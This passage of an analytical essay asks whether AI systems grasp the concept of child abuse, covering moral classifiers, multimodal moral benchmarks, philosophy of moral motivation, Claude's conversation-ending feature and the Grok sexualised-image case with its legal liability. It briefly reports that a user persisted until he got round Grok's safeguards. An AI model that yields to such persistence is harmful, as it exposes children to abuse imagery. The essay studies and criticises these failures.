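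The researchers then edited the hidden states during the first five steps until the probe's output put the object somewhere else, keeping the description and starting noise the same. The object in the new picture overlapped the intended outline with a median Dice coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original object. In one series of edits, they moved a motorbike across a scene. Edits to the distance information also changed the pictures as predicted.

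As with Othello-GPT's board, the training data never showed the property directly, but the network represented and used it. This is good evidence against the idea that image models learn only which pixels go together. However, the property is geometric, and a generator could represent a toddler as standing in front of a pond without representing that the toddler might be in danger.

### What a picture of a child leaves out

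None of these studies looked for an internal state for "child". If a generator has one, it presumably learned it from captioned pictures, so the state would represent how people described as children tend to look. Whether someone is a child depends on when they were born, and a small eighteen-year-old can look younger than a tall fifteen-year-old. Other facts that matter to abuse are at least as hard to see in a picture.

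| Fact | What a picture may show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Age | A young face, a small body | The date of birth |
| Dependence | An adult beside a child | Whether he is her father, her doctor or a stranger |
| Consent | An expression | Whether the person was able to consent at all |
| Injury | A bruise | Its cause, and any harm that leaves no mark |

The four-part test for the concept of child abuse applies more directly to systems that judge pictures than to image generators, which give no verdicts or reasons. A system that judges pictures should recognise abuse without the usual signs, but a photograph of a seven-year-old at a kitchen table may show an ordinary afternoon or her third day alone. The system should also infer consequences that may appear only years later, and distinguish abuse from medical care, which is sometimes impossible from the picture alone.

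A case that Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* in August 2022 illustrates the last of these difficulties. Two fathers had, in separate incidents, photographed their toddlers' genitals for medical reasons. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* recounts that Google wrongly flagged the photographs as child sexual abuse material and locked both men's accounts. One father lived in San Francisco. According to Gizmodo, his wife sent the photographs to their medical provider, a doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered. Google disabled the father's account two days after he took the photographs. It also reported him to a national child-protection centre, which passed the report to law enforcement.

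Police in San Francisco and Houston quickly cleared the two fathers, according to EFF, a digital-rights organisation. Google still refused to restore the San Francisco father's account, even after he sent the company the police finding that no crime had occurred. EFF blames both Google's software and its human reviewers.

Google's software may have represented the child's age and the nudity accurately. The photographs were innocent because of why the parents took them and whom they sent them to, and neither fact was in the pixels. A program that receives only a photograph has to classify identical photographs the same way. Suppose that of ten identical photographs, nine come from worried parents and one from an abuser. The most accurate program would classify all ten as innocent and be wrong about one. Better training on pictures could not reduce that error, but giving the program the parents'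 message to the doctor could. A human reviewer who saw only the photograph would have the same limitation, so the mistake is weak evidence about whether the software had a concept of abuse.

Even when the relevant facts are visible, a system has to get the relations between people right. A picture of a boy comforting a man contains the same two people as a picture of a man comforting a boy. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025) compared three systems that match pictures with descriptions. One was a diffusion model adapted into a classifier, which chooses the description that best helps it estimate the noise in a picture. None of the three reliably combined relations with objects. This is a serious weakness for judging abuse, which largely depends on what one person is doing to another.

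Researchers could test harmlessly whether an image generator connects childhood with dependence. A model might draw an adult holding a toddler's hand beside a road just because photographs often show this, so researchers could have it draw the same pair beside a hazard nobody has photographed, such as a methane lake on one of Saturn's moons. If the adult still usually held the toddler's hand, but rarely held another adult's, the model would seem to link young children with a need for protection. It could also have learned only that toddlers in pictures tend to be holding someone's hand, so the researchers should include safe places too, where hand-holding should be less common if the model links it to protection.

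### Whether models register disturbing scenes

Systems that relate pictures to text learn from captions as well as pixels, and captions often mention what is happening in a picture. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has two networks, one for pictures and one for text, trained on 400 million captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption would receive similar lists of numbers. The generator that Chen and colleagues studied uses CLIP's text network to read descriptions.

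Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, tested whether CLIP represents moral content in photographs. They used a collection that 2,716 people had rated from morally bad to morally good. Without changing CLIP, they learned two lists of numbers, one to match the bad photographs and one to match the good ones, and classified each new photograph by the list it matched more closely. The best version classified 96.3% of photographs correctly, and sixty training photographs were enough to exceed 90%. An older type of network, trained on object labels instead of captions, reached between 78% and 85%.

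CLIP had evidently learned much of this distinction from captioned pictures, since the classifier needed so few examples to draw it. But the researchers left out the photographs that people had rated as neutral, which would have been the hardest to classify. Bad scenes also tend to be unpleasant to look at, so the classifier may have been detecting unpleasantness.

The classifier's results on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million pictures, support that suspicion. It flagged 40,501 of them, most commonly pictures of gas masks, guillotines and revolvers. It also flagged hundreds of pictures of ticks and spiders, which don't show any wrongdoing. However, the researchers were looking for anything offensive, threatening or likely to cause anxiety, which is a broader category than wrongdoing. The classifier also found scenes of cruelty that an earlier human survey had missed. Schramowski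 and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may mainly reflect the views of the people who rated the photographs.

*Zero-shot Visual Commonsense Immorality Prediction* (2022) trained a classifier to recognise immoral acts in written descriptions, then applied it to pictures, which CLIP represents in the same space as text. If this works, the classifier can't depend on the look of training pictures, because it was trained only on text. It could still depend on subjects, such as weapons, that often go with immoral acts in both text and pictures.

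Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025), in *MoralCLIP*, argue that CLIP was not designed to interpret the moral side of a scene, and they retrained it to do so. They gave each picture and caption labels for the moral concerns it expressed, such as care or betrayal, and calculated how similar the labels of any two items were:

moral similarity = 2 × (number of labels they share) / (number of different labels in total) − 1

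A picture labelled "care" and a caption labelled "care" and "fairness" share one label out of two, so their similarity is 2 × 1/2 − 1 = 0. Similarity ranges from −1 for no shared labels to 1 for identical labels. Training then pushed items with similar labels closer together, even if they showed different things. According to Condez and colleagues, this improved the model's handling of moral content in both pictures and text.

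This is consistent with Schramowski and colleagues' success, since a model can contain moral information without arranging pictures by it. But a classifier built on CLIP labeled most of the pictures Condez and colleagues used, and people checked only a sample, so the retrained model may have inherited some of CLIP's associations.

Newer models can process a description of an action together with a picture of the scene where it happens. In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested six of these models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. They paired each of 8,444 computer-generated pictures with several possible actions, and people rated how acceptable each action was in that setting. In one example, someone who feels overheated accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. The picture shows a concerned older person helping someone in a public place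 in daylight, and people rated the action as neutral, although it sounds risky from the description alone.

The researchers took pairs of actions in the same scene that people had rated at least one point apart on a five-point scale, and checked whether a model rated the better one higher. The models got 53% to 62% of the pairs right, depending on the model and the instructions, while guessing would give 50%. An individual rater agreed with the combined ratings of the other two 72% of the time. The scoring may explain part of the models' difficulty, because a model that gave both actions the same whole number got half a point. But the researchers scored people's ties the same way, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

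Park and colleagues used another model to judge which evidence each of the models' explanations relied on. In 54% to 79% of cases where people said the picture mattered, it judged that the explanation relied on the text alone or on no clear evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never invented visual details, but it had the highest rate of this failure. Even when an explanation seemed to rely on the picture, replacing the picture with a grey patch often left the rating unchanged. The judging model agreed with human readers only 71.5% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the grey-patch test doesn't require it to agree with people about every explanation.

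*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that pictures can also make models' moral judgements worse. Models were less sensitive to overall consequences, less bound by moral rules and more inclined towards self-interest when they saw moral dilemmas as images than when they read them as text. Companies' text-based training in good behaviour did not prevent this. A model's moral judgements about text are therefore a poor guide to how it will judge a photograph.

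In a case like the San Francisco father's, a current model could receive the parents' message, which Google's software apparently did not take into account, together with the photographs. That is an advance, because the message shows why the photographs were taken. But Park and colleagues' results suggest that the model might base its classification on the message and barely use the photographs. To show that it had used both, researchers would need cases in which a picture changes the meaning of the accompanying words.

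### Whether an image proves what a model trained on

When an image generator produces sexual imagery of children, some people conclude that it must have trained on such imagery. Others reply that it could instead have combined what it learned from ordinary pictures of children and sexual images of adults. Both sides sometimes treat the generated image as sufficient evidence.

In December 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of captioned pictures that developers had used to train popular generators. O'Brien and Hadero (2023) covered the finding for the Associated Press in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual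 Abuse* put the total at 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside checks had confirmed 1,008. LAION, the organisation that built the dataset, took it offline and released a cleaned version in 2024.

The researchers established this by examining the dataset. They couldn't have established it from generated images, because a generator can draw things that were not in its training data. Okawa and colleagues' model, for example, drew small blue triangles without having seen any. But the fact that models can combine attributes doesn't show that any particular generator's training data were free of abuse images. Such images can be in a dataset without its users knowing, as they were in LAION-5B.

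404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) states that any model trained on LAION-5B was trained on abusive material. This is true of models trained on the whole dataset. However, LAION-5B consists of links to pictures, and a developer who used only part of it, or filtered it first, may have left out the abusive entries. Investigators need a record of what the developer used to know whether a given model was trained on them.

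If a generated image nearly matches a particular known photograph, down to incidental details, that is strong evidence that the model memorised the photograph, because combining attributes would be unlikely to reproduce it by chance. Diffusion models do memorise some of their training pictures, and Sethi and colleagues note that duplicates in the data are one factor. But the absence of a near match proves little, because a model can learn from a picture without memorising it.

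Even a complete record of the training data would not show how much the abuse images affected what a model can draw. A few thousand pictures among billions might have made a large difference, or almost none. In Okawa and colleagues' experiments, the model needed about ten pictures of large blue circles to start learning to change colour, and more to learn to change shape. Researchers could test the effect with a harmless stand-in, such as pictures of horses wearing snorkels. They would train one model on data that include a few thousand of these pictures and another on the same data without them, then compare how well each draws a horse wearing a snorkel.

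Okawa and colleagues suggest that developers might prevent a model from learning a harmful concept by keeping the number of examples below a threshold, without having to find every one. Their main result limits how far this could work, because the threshold applied to attributes the model had no other way to learn, whereas the model learned to draw small blue triangles from data that contained none. Removing abuse images from a dataset stops a model from training on records of real children's abuse, but it doesn't guarantee that the model can't produce new images of the same kind.

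## Whether understanding abuse requires experience or concern

If a system passed every test described so far, it would recognise neglect in files that never use the word, tell a vaccination from an assault and give the right reasons for its verdicts. A sceptic could still say that it doesn't understand abuse, because nothing is at stake for it. This objection could mean that the system has never felt pain or fear, or that it doesn't care what happens to the child. The two claims need separate arguments, because a torturer can know what pain is like without caring about his victim.

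### Knowing what pain is like

The argument from experience runs:

1. Abuse is wrong largely because it makes children suffer.
2. Nobody fully grasps what suffering is without having suffered.
3. Language models have never suffered.
4. So language models do not fully grasp what is wrong with abuse.

But people often understand harms they have never undergone. A midwife with no children, for example, may understand the pain of labour. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that morality depends on feeling but accepts that someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour. She thinks some sense of what pain and pleasure are like is enough, although people who have been through something similar usually empathise more easily.

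This removes the demand for the same experience but still requires some experience to start from, as when a midwife imagines something worse than her own broken wrist. If step 3 is right, a language model has no experience it could use in this way.

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, considers what such a system could still understand. He imagines "pure thinkers", beings that can think but have never been able to sense anything or form mental images. He argues that a pure thinker could prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and could think about itself, about causes and about truth. He thinks research on human concepts doesn't rule this out. It suggests that some concepts, such as "red", depend partly on the senses, but the evidence is much weaker for "two".

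Chalmers thinks a pure thinker could not fully possess some concepts, including "painful". He compares the pure thinker to Mary, who in a well-known thought experiment has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows all the science of colour, yet seems to learn something when she first sees a red object. Until then she can use the word "red" correctly, but only by relying on people who have seen red things or on her knowledge of how colours relate to one another.

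A pure thinker that could also read and write could think about more things, such as Barack Obama, because other people's use of his name traces back to him. By the same reasoning, it could think about children. It could also grasp dependence, consent and exploitation, which are mostly matters of relationships and capacities. But it would only partly grasp injury. It could know how long a fracture takes to heal and that the child will cry when someone touches her arm, without knowing how the arm feels. If Chalmers is right, the argument from experience succeeds, but it shows only that the system lacks a full grasp of one part of abuse.

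Chalmers argues that thought doesn't require senses, but he doesn't claim that language models think. Although his pure thinkers never feel pain, they are conscious because they experience their own thinking. His argument leaves open whether something with no experience of any kind could understand anything.

Lacking the experience could still make a practical difference. Véliz describes feeling as the basis of an "internal moral lab", in which people imagine an action's consequences and flinch at the thought of hurting someone. A teacher who remembers being laughed at can foresee how a boy would feel if she read his poem to the class as a joke, even if nobody has told her not to read out poems. A model would have to infer this from what people have written about humiliation.

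Text may contain much of what a model needs to learn about pain. Chalmers cites studies by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues suggesting that a model trained on text about colours arranges them in nearly the same way as a model that has also processed images. Researchers could try something similar with pain by asking people who have had burns, cramps and toothache how alike these feel, then comparing the answers with the distances between a model's hidden states for the same pains. A close match would suggest that the model could predict a good deal about what hurts and how, but it would not show that the model knows what a burn feels like.

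### Judging an act wrong without caring

The claim that understanding abuse requires concern comes from an older dispute about moral judgement in people. Internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without being moved, at least slightly, to avoid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) explains one of their main arguments, that people's motives reliably change with their moral judgements. If a woman who protests outside abortion clinics comes to believe that abortion is permissible, we expect her to stop protesting. Externalists think a moral judgement moves someone only if they also have a suitable desire, such as a desire to do what is right. Most people have such desires, so externalists expect the same change in the protester.

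Internalists and externalists disagree about the amoralist, a person who makes moral judgements and is wholly unmoved by them. Such a person might say that beating a child is wrong and explain why, yet have no inclination to stop it. Internalists say that the amoralist is insincere, does not fully grasp moral concepts, or uses "wrong" in an "inverted-commas" sense, to mean what other people call wrong. Their example of this last use is an unrepentant criminal who hopes for a shorter sentence and tells the judge that he knows what he did was "wrong". Externalists think we can imagine an amoralist who means what he says.

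A chatbot that registers a request as harmful and answers it anyway looks rather like an amoralist, someone who judges acts to be wrong but has no motivation to avoid them. Internalists hold that moral judgement requires some motivation, so for them the chatbot's internal state could at most represent what people call wrong. Externalists hold that it doesn't, so they could count the state as a real moral judgement, provided it represents wrongdoing and not only harm.

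Most commercial chatbots usually refuse such requests, but whether this counts as motivation depends on what a desire is. Philosophers often distinguish belief from desire by "direction of fit", in which a belief should change to match the world, while a desire aims to change the world to match it. This definition doesn't require feeling, so a chatbot's stable tendency to steer conversations away from harm might qualify. But a thermostat might also count as wanting the room to be warm, so many people would say the definition leaves out what matters most.

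Some internalists have weakened their claim because of difficult cases. The encyclopedia describes a woman who spends 20 years helping the sick and poor, decides that she has done enough, and is no longer moved to help although she still thinks she ought to. It seems wrong to say that she has lost her moral concepts. On one view, it is enough that her related judgements moved her in the past, or, on another, that beliefs like hers move people in her community. An unmoved chatbot might meet the second condition if it belonged to the community whose writing it learned from, but learning from people's writing would make it a member only in a weak sense.

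### What psychopaths know

Psychopaths may be real amoralists. They usually reason normally and know the prevailing moral rules, but they often hurt people and show no remorse. If internalists are right, we would expect psychopaths to lack ordinary moral concepts.

The usual test comes from the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who studied how children distinguish moral rules from conventions. A researcher might ask a child whether it is wrong to hit another child, and whether it is wrong to talk in class without raising a hand. The researcher then asks whether each would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or at a school with no rule against it. By age four, most children say that hitting would still be wrong but talking would not.

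In 1995, James Blair gave a version of this test to ten psychopathic and ten other prisoners, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* reports that the other prisoners answered much as ordinary adults do, while the psychopaths treated both kinds of rule alike. Jesse Prinz concluded that psychopaths don't have normal moral concepts, and Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine argued that psychopaths don't mean what other people mean by moral words. Victor Kumar drew the more cautious conclusion that psychopaths grasp moral concepts incompletely and make "proto moral judgments".

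According to *Psychopaths and blame*, the psychopaths Blair studied tended to say that nothing on the list was acceptable, whoever allowed it. Some of these readings would predict different mistakes. Neil Levy, for example, argued that psychopaths see every offence as a breach of convention. If so, they should think a teacher can make hitting acceptable by allowing it.

| Would it be acceptable if the teacher allowed it? | Hitting | Talking in class |
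|---|---|---|
| Most people's answers | No | Yes |
| Answers that Levy's view predicts for psychopaths | Yes | Yes |
| Answers that Blair's psychopaths tended to give | No | No |

One explanation is that psychopaths lack empathy and so can't see how hitting someone differs from breaking a convention. Another is that prisoners who want to seem reformed have a reason to condemn everything. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to prevent such tactical answers by giving 109 offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy a forced-choice version of the task. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he distinguished moral from conventional wrongs.

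The new study was much larger than Blair's, and its format addressed a plausible flaw in his. Aharoni and colleagues concluded only that the data were insufficient to show that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong, which doesn't prove that psychopaths have normal moral concepts. A 2013 review, which shared an author with the new study, found that any deficits in psychopaths' moral judgement seem subtle.

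The test may also partly measure how serious an offence seems. The encyclopedia describes a study in which the conventional offences seemed as serious to children as the moral ones, and ordinary children no longer told the two apart.

In another study, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students read moral dilemmas and said both whether an action was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would act for the greater good, typically by harming someone, but were no more likely to call this acceptable. However, students with such traits are not violent offenders. *Beyond Trolleyology* also reports an online study which suggests that psychopathy may affect both people's personal standards and their understanding of what society considers wrong.

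People with damage to the ventromedial cortex, an area at the front of the brain, raise the same question. Adina Roskies argued that some of them are a "walking counterexample" to internalism. They score normally on intelligence tests and reason normally about moral questions, but often fail to act on their judgements. They also don't show the slight skin sweating that emotionally charged stimuli cause in other people. Kennett and Fine replied that these patients may lack moral concepts, or may be motivated after all.

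On balance, the evidence suggests that people can identify moral wrongs without much concern about them. Even if a model is indifferent to abuse, then, that is a poor reason to deny that it has the concept. An internalist could still answer that psychopaths pass these tests by predicting what others would say, which is the facsimile problem applied to people. The evidence from psychopaths also doesn't show that experience is unnecessary, because they have felt pain and fear.

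### Moral zombies

Véliz combines the two requirements in an argument about algorithms. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way, but has no experience. A moral zombie could give to charity or betray a friend, but it would never feel sympathy or guilt. Véliz thinks that algorithms are something like moral zombies, although they resemble people only in some of the tasks they perform. Her argument is roughly this:

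1. A moral agent acts for moral reasons and answers to others for what it does.
2. Only a being that knows what suffering is like, and is moved by it, can treat someone's suffering as a reason.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it moves for the reason the woman gave, since it has never felt pain. Véliz thinks an algorithm's "values" could only be items on a list, each with a number for its importance. She admits she can't prove step 3, but she puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that algorithms feel. She also suggests that feeling may require a biological body.

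Véliz also expected an algorithm's lack of feeling to affect its behaviour. If a programmer told it not to make people cry, it would refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but the algorithm would still be following a substitute for morality, which would fail in some new case. This argument applies better to programs that follow written rules than to chatbots, which can explain why children should be vaccinated even if it makes them cry, without anyone having written that exception. Véliz also wrote that no one can persuade an algorithm by giving it reasons, but a user can often change a chatbot's answer by pointing out a relevant fact. She could reply that the fact is just another input to a system without feelings.

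Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defended the opposite view in 2004, under the name "mind-less morality". They held that an agent is morally accountable for any good or evil it is the source of, and that responsibility, unlike accountability, requires the right intentions. Véliz answers that identifying someone as a moral agent already means treating them as responsible.

A different reply accepts Véliz's view of responsibility but disputes step 2. Suppose the zombie stops standing on anyone's foot when it hurts, whether the person complains or only winces, but would stay put if moving would let the person fall off a cliff. The person's pain then explains what the zombie does in much the way that a reason would, and we could predict its behaviour by asking what someone should do about the pain. Véliz can insist that the zombie deserves no praise for moving, because nothing matters to it,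 but a system might understand why a request would hurt a child and still deserve no credit for refusing it. Her argument may therefore show that algorithms are not moral agents without showing that they lack the concept of abuse.

She also argues, on practical grounds, that calling algorithms moral agents would let the people who design and use them escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful about the label, but it is not evidence about what goes on inside a model.

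### Claude's ability to end conversations

Véliz considers the objection that a chess program isn't a moral agent only because it can do nothing but play chess. She answers that if the program were morally opposed to its work, it could at least "shut itself off in protest". In August 2025, Anthropic gave two chatbot models an ability that looks a little like this. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced that they could end a conversation in the company's consumer chat services when a user was persistently harmful or abusive.

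The decision followed a preliminary welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4, carried out before its release. Anthropic looked both at what the model said it preferred and at how it behaved, and reported a "robust and consistent aversion to harm". The requests that Claude was averse to included ones for sexual content involving minors and for information that would help someone commit large-scale violence. Anthropic described three behaviours:

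- Claude strongly preferred not to take part in harmful tasks.
- It showed what the company called "apparent distress" when real users sought harmful content.
- When it could end conversations with simulated users, it tended to end the harmful ones.

These behaviours mostly occurred when users kept asking after Claude had repeatedly refused and tried to change the subject. Anthropic instructs Claude to end a conversation only as a last resort or at the user's request, and not when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can immediately start a new conversation, or edit an earlier message to continue from there. Anthropic says it is "highly uncertain" about the moral status of Claude and other language models. It presents the feature as an easy precaution in case models have welfare that such conversations could harm.

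A sceptic can explain all three behaviours by training. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes Claude as "programmed" to reject requests involving violence, abuse or illegal activity. A model that has learned to decline such requests should also tend to choose other tasks when it can, and ending the conversation is another way to decline. People who face these requests often write that they are upset, so a model that learned from their writing may produce similar words. Anthropic also told Claude when to end conversations, so its doing so is hardly spontaneous. Because Anthropic reserved the feature for extreme cases, we can learn little from the test by The Decoder's reporter, in which the model kept chatting.

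The sceptic's explanation doesn't prove that Claude feels nothing. Paramedics train for years to stay calm in an emergency, and their calm is still real. But we have other reasons to think paramedics feel things, such as their similarity to us, and those reasons are much weaker for Claude. We would expect Claude to behave the same way whether or not it felt distress, so its behaviour is weak evidence either way.

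Tests could show more about the preference, if not about the feeling. Researchers could check whether Claude also avoids kinds of harm its training never covered, and whether it avoids a harmful task even when that means giving up one it tends to choose. If Claude did both, its preference would be more than a habit of refusing certain subjects.

Even real distress would not by itself show concern for a child. A woman who walks out of a film about a cruel father may be thinking of the boy, or only of herself. Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end conversations mainly to protect Claude's possible welfare, and ending a conversation does little for any child. Concern would show more clearly if a user mentioned that a child was in danger, since a person who cared would keep talking and try to get help. But Anthropic has told Claude not to end the conversation in such cases, so staying might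 show only that it was following instructions.

### Emotion-like states and what no probe can settle

Looking inside a model avoids some of the problems with relying on its words and behaviour. Yu and colleagues found that a Llama model has features related to emotional distress. But a model needs some representation of distress just to predict the text of a story about a frightened girl. The feature could represent her fear without the model being in any state like fear.

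To find a state that works more like an emotion, researchers could look for a feature that becomes active both when a user persists with abusive requests and when the model reads about other people's distress, and then suppress it. If the model then ended fewer conversations but still described the girl's fear correctly, the feature would be doing one of the things distress does in people, which is to push them to leave a bad situation. Researchers would also have to check that suppressing the feature had not simply weakened the model's tendency to refuse.

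This experiment could not show that the model felt anything. A philosophical zombie has no experience, yet every scan of its brain would look the same as a scan of a person's. If zombies are possible, no measurement of internal states can by itself prove that a system has experience. Some philosophers deny that zombies are possible because they think having an experience is nothing more than having states with certain causes and effects. For them, the experiment would be evidence of feeling, but we can't tell from the measurements whether their theory is right.

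Some of the other disagreements would remain even if we knew everything about how a chatbot works and behaves. An internalist and an externalist could still disagree about whether a judgement that doesn't motivate the chatbot is a moral judgement. Nor could we use a probe to determine whether a system that knows everything about injury except how it feels understands abuse. The answer depends partly on why we are asking. An agency that wants software to sort its case files needs reliable verdicts on new cases, and may not mind that the software has never been hurt. Parents choosing someone to look after their daughter would want that person to care about her.

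## What the argument implies for blame and safeguards

People also ask what a chatbot understands because they want to know whom to blame for what it produces. After Grok sexualised photographs of women and children, critics argued that xAI was responsible because Grok was only a machine. xAI also argued that Grok was only a machine, but concluded that its users were responsible.

### The toaster and the pen

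The critics were responding to headlines about Grok's apology. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* argued that treating the chatbot as a self-aware actor lets the people who made the decisions "completely off the hook". Lit Hub argued similarly, comparing such coverage to blaming a toaster for burnt toast.

In early January 2026, an X user called DogeDesigner answered criticism of Grok's images by comparing the chatbot to a pen, according to Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026). Musk and X's official account replied to the post with a warning to users. *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) quotes Musk as saying that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would suffer "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content".

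xAI later made a tool comparison of its own. On 14 July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) quotes the complaint's description of Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control".

Other parts of the complaint fit that description badly. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) explains that xAI also alleges that Grok refused the man's requests because they broke its content rules, and that he persisted until he got round its safeguards. A pen can't refuse to write, but something in xAI's system, either Grok's language model or a separate filter, evidently distinguished some requests from others.

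Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, disputes the word "neutral". A company chooses its model's training data, gives the model standing instructions, and can rewrite users' requests before the model processes them. It can also check finished pictures and block them. X published Grok's pictures automatically, which image-editing programs generally don't do. This doesn't clear users of blame, but it shows that the company's choices also helped determine what appeared.

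### The scale of the case

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X in the nine days from 31 December 2025 to 8 January 2026, according to the *New York Times* report *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, each published an estimate of how many were sexualised.

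| | *New York Times* | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | A random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | Just over 3 million of 4.6 million |

The estimates differ partly because CCDH counted more kinds of people and covered two more days. It also used a broad definition of "sexualised", which included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Its sample of 20,000 images contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000 among all 4.6 million images. Because the estimate rests on only 101 images, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

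Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot* (2026) quotes Musk's statement on 14 January that he was not aware of any "naked underage images" made by Grok, to which he added "Literally zero". CCDH's figure doesn't directly contradict him, because its definition includes children who are wearing something. But people suing xAI allege that users made far worse images with Grok.

In the nine days before 31 December, Grok had posted only 311,762 images, so its output rose about fourteenfold. Grok's understanding presumably changed very little in that time. Deepfake Watch reports that xAI had introduced one-click image editing on 29 December, and Conger and colleagues trace the surge to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. The number of images fell sharply after X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 January. People's decisions therefore had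 a large effect on the amount of harm, and they did not need a theory of machine understanding to make those decisions.

### Why neither view settles who is responsible

If the sceptics are right, Grok understands nothing, just as a pen or a car understands nothing. We don't blame a pen's manufacturer when someone uses the pen to write a threatening letter, but we do blame a carmaker for a crash if it sold the car knowing that the brakes fail. The difference is in what each manufacturer knew and could have prevented.

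If Grok does have a concept of harm, who is to blame still depends on those facts. A guard dog can tell strangers from family, but an owner who knows it bites and leaves the gate open is still to blame when it attacks a visitor. Even if a future model were a moral agent and deserved some blame, this would not reduce anyone else's blame, just as two people who carry out a robbery can each be fully responsible for it.

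German criminal law treats the question in much the same way. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines who could be criminally liable when someone uses a model to generate realistic child sexual abuse material. It starts with a basic case, in which a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose image model and deliberately makes such material, and then changes one circumstance at a time, such as the model's safeguards or terms of use. A pair of public prosecutors and a pair of legal scholars analysed the cases separately, then resolved their differences.

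They concluded that the user is the main offender. The person legally responsible for the model, such as a company's representative, a researcher or an independent developer, may be guilty of aiding and abetting. Both offences require intent, so carelessness isn't enough. But a provider who foresees that people will use the model this way and accepts the risk may have the necessary intent.

| Circumstance | Effect on the provider's position |
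|---|---|
| The model has state-of-the-art safeguards when the user gains access | Aiding and abetting is unlikely |
| It has no safeguards, or outdated ones | This may show that the provider consciously accepted the risk |
| The terms of use forbid such images | They give no protection and may show that the provider foresaw the risk |
| The service stores illegal images without the provider's knowledge | The provider isn't liable, but must act without delay after finding out |
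| The provider knows that users share such images through the service and allows it | The provider may be liable for helping to distribute them |

None of these circumstances concerns what the model understands. German criminal law holds only individual people liable, because it treats a crime as a conscious decision to break the law. That would exclude Grok regardless of what researchers found in its hidden states, but it also excludes xAI, since a company has no consciousness either. The argument that xAI must be liable because Grok has no mind is therefore weak in a German criminal court, which would have to ask what particular people at xAI knew and accepted.

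xAI's own figures could be used on either side. Brittain (2026), in *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*, quotes its claim to have suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and made 73,604 reports to the US national centre for missing and exploited children. A lawyer for the company could present these figures as evidence of working safeguards, while a prosecutor could present them as evidence that the company knew how often people misused Grok. By January, at the latest, the public outcry had made it hard for anyone running Grok to be unaware of the problem.

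Mojica-Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only one country's law, that other German lawyers might disagree with their reading of it, and that they knew of no criminal proceedings against a provider of generative AI. They also left out images that sexualise a child without depicting overt abuse, so CCDH's 23,000 images can't be counted as 23,000 offences of the kind they studied. The nearest precedent they describe is from 1998, when a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because customers had reached abuse material through its internet service. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year.

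American plaintiffs are making a similar argument about knowledge in civil courts. Three victims allege in a class action that xAI "knowingly designed" and profited from a generator that could produce such images, according to their law firm, Lieff Cabraser (2026). Michigan Public (2026) reported in July that two more plaintiffs had joined and that the suit also named Stability AI, another maker of image generators. In a separate case in San José, the parties were still disputing where it should be heard and whether to pause it, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026).

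Research on what models represent could still affect such cases indirectly. If researchers showed that a model's hidden states reliably distinguish abusive requests from innocent ones, and that developers could cheaply use this to stop abuse, a developer who knowingly ignored the method would find it harder to claim that it could have done nothing more. Under the German analysis, the method might come to count as part of the state of the art. The research would then be evidence about the developer's choices, even though nobody blamed the model.

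### Monitoring hidden states

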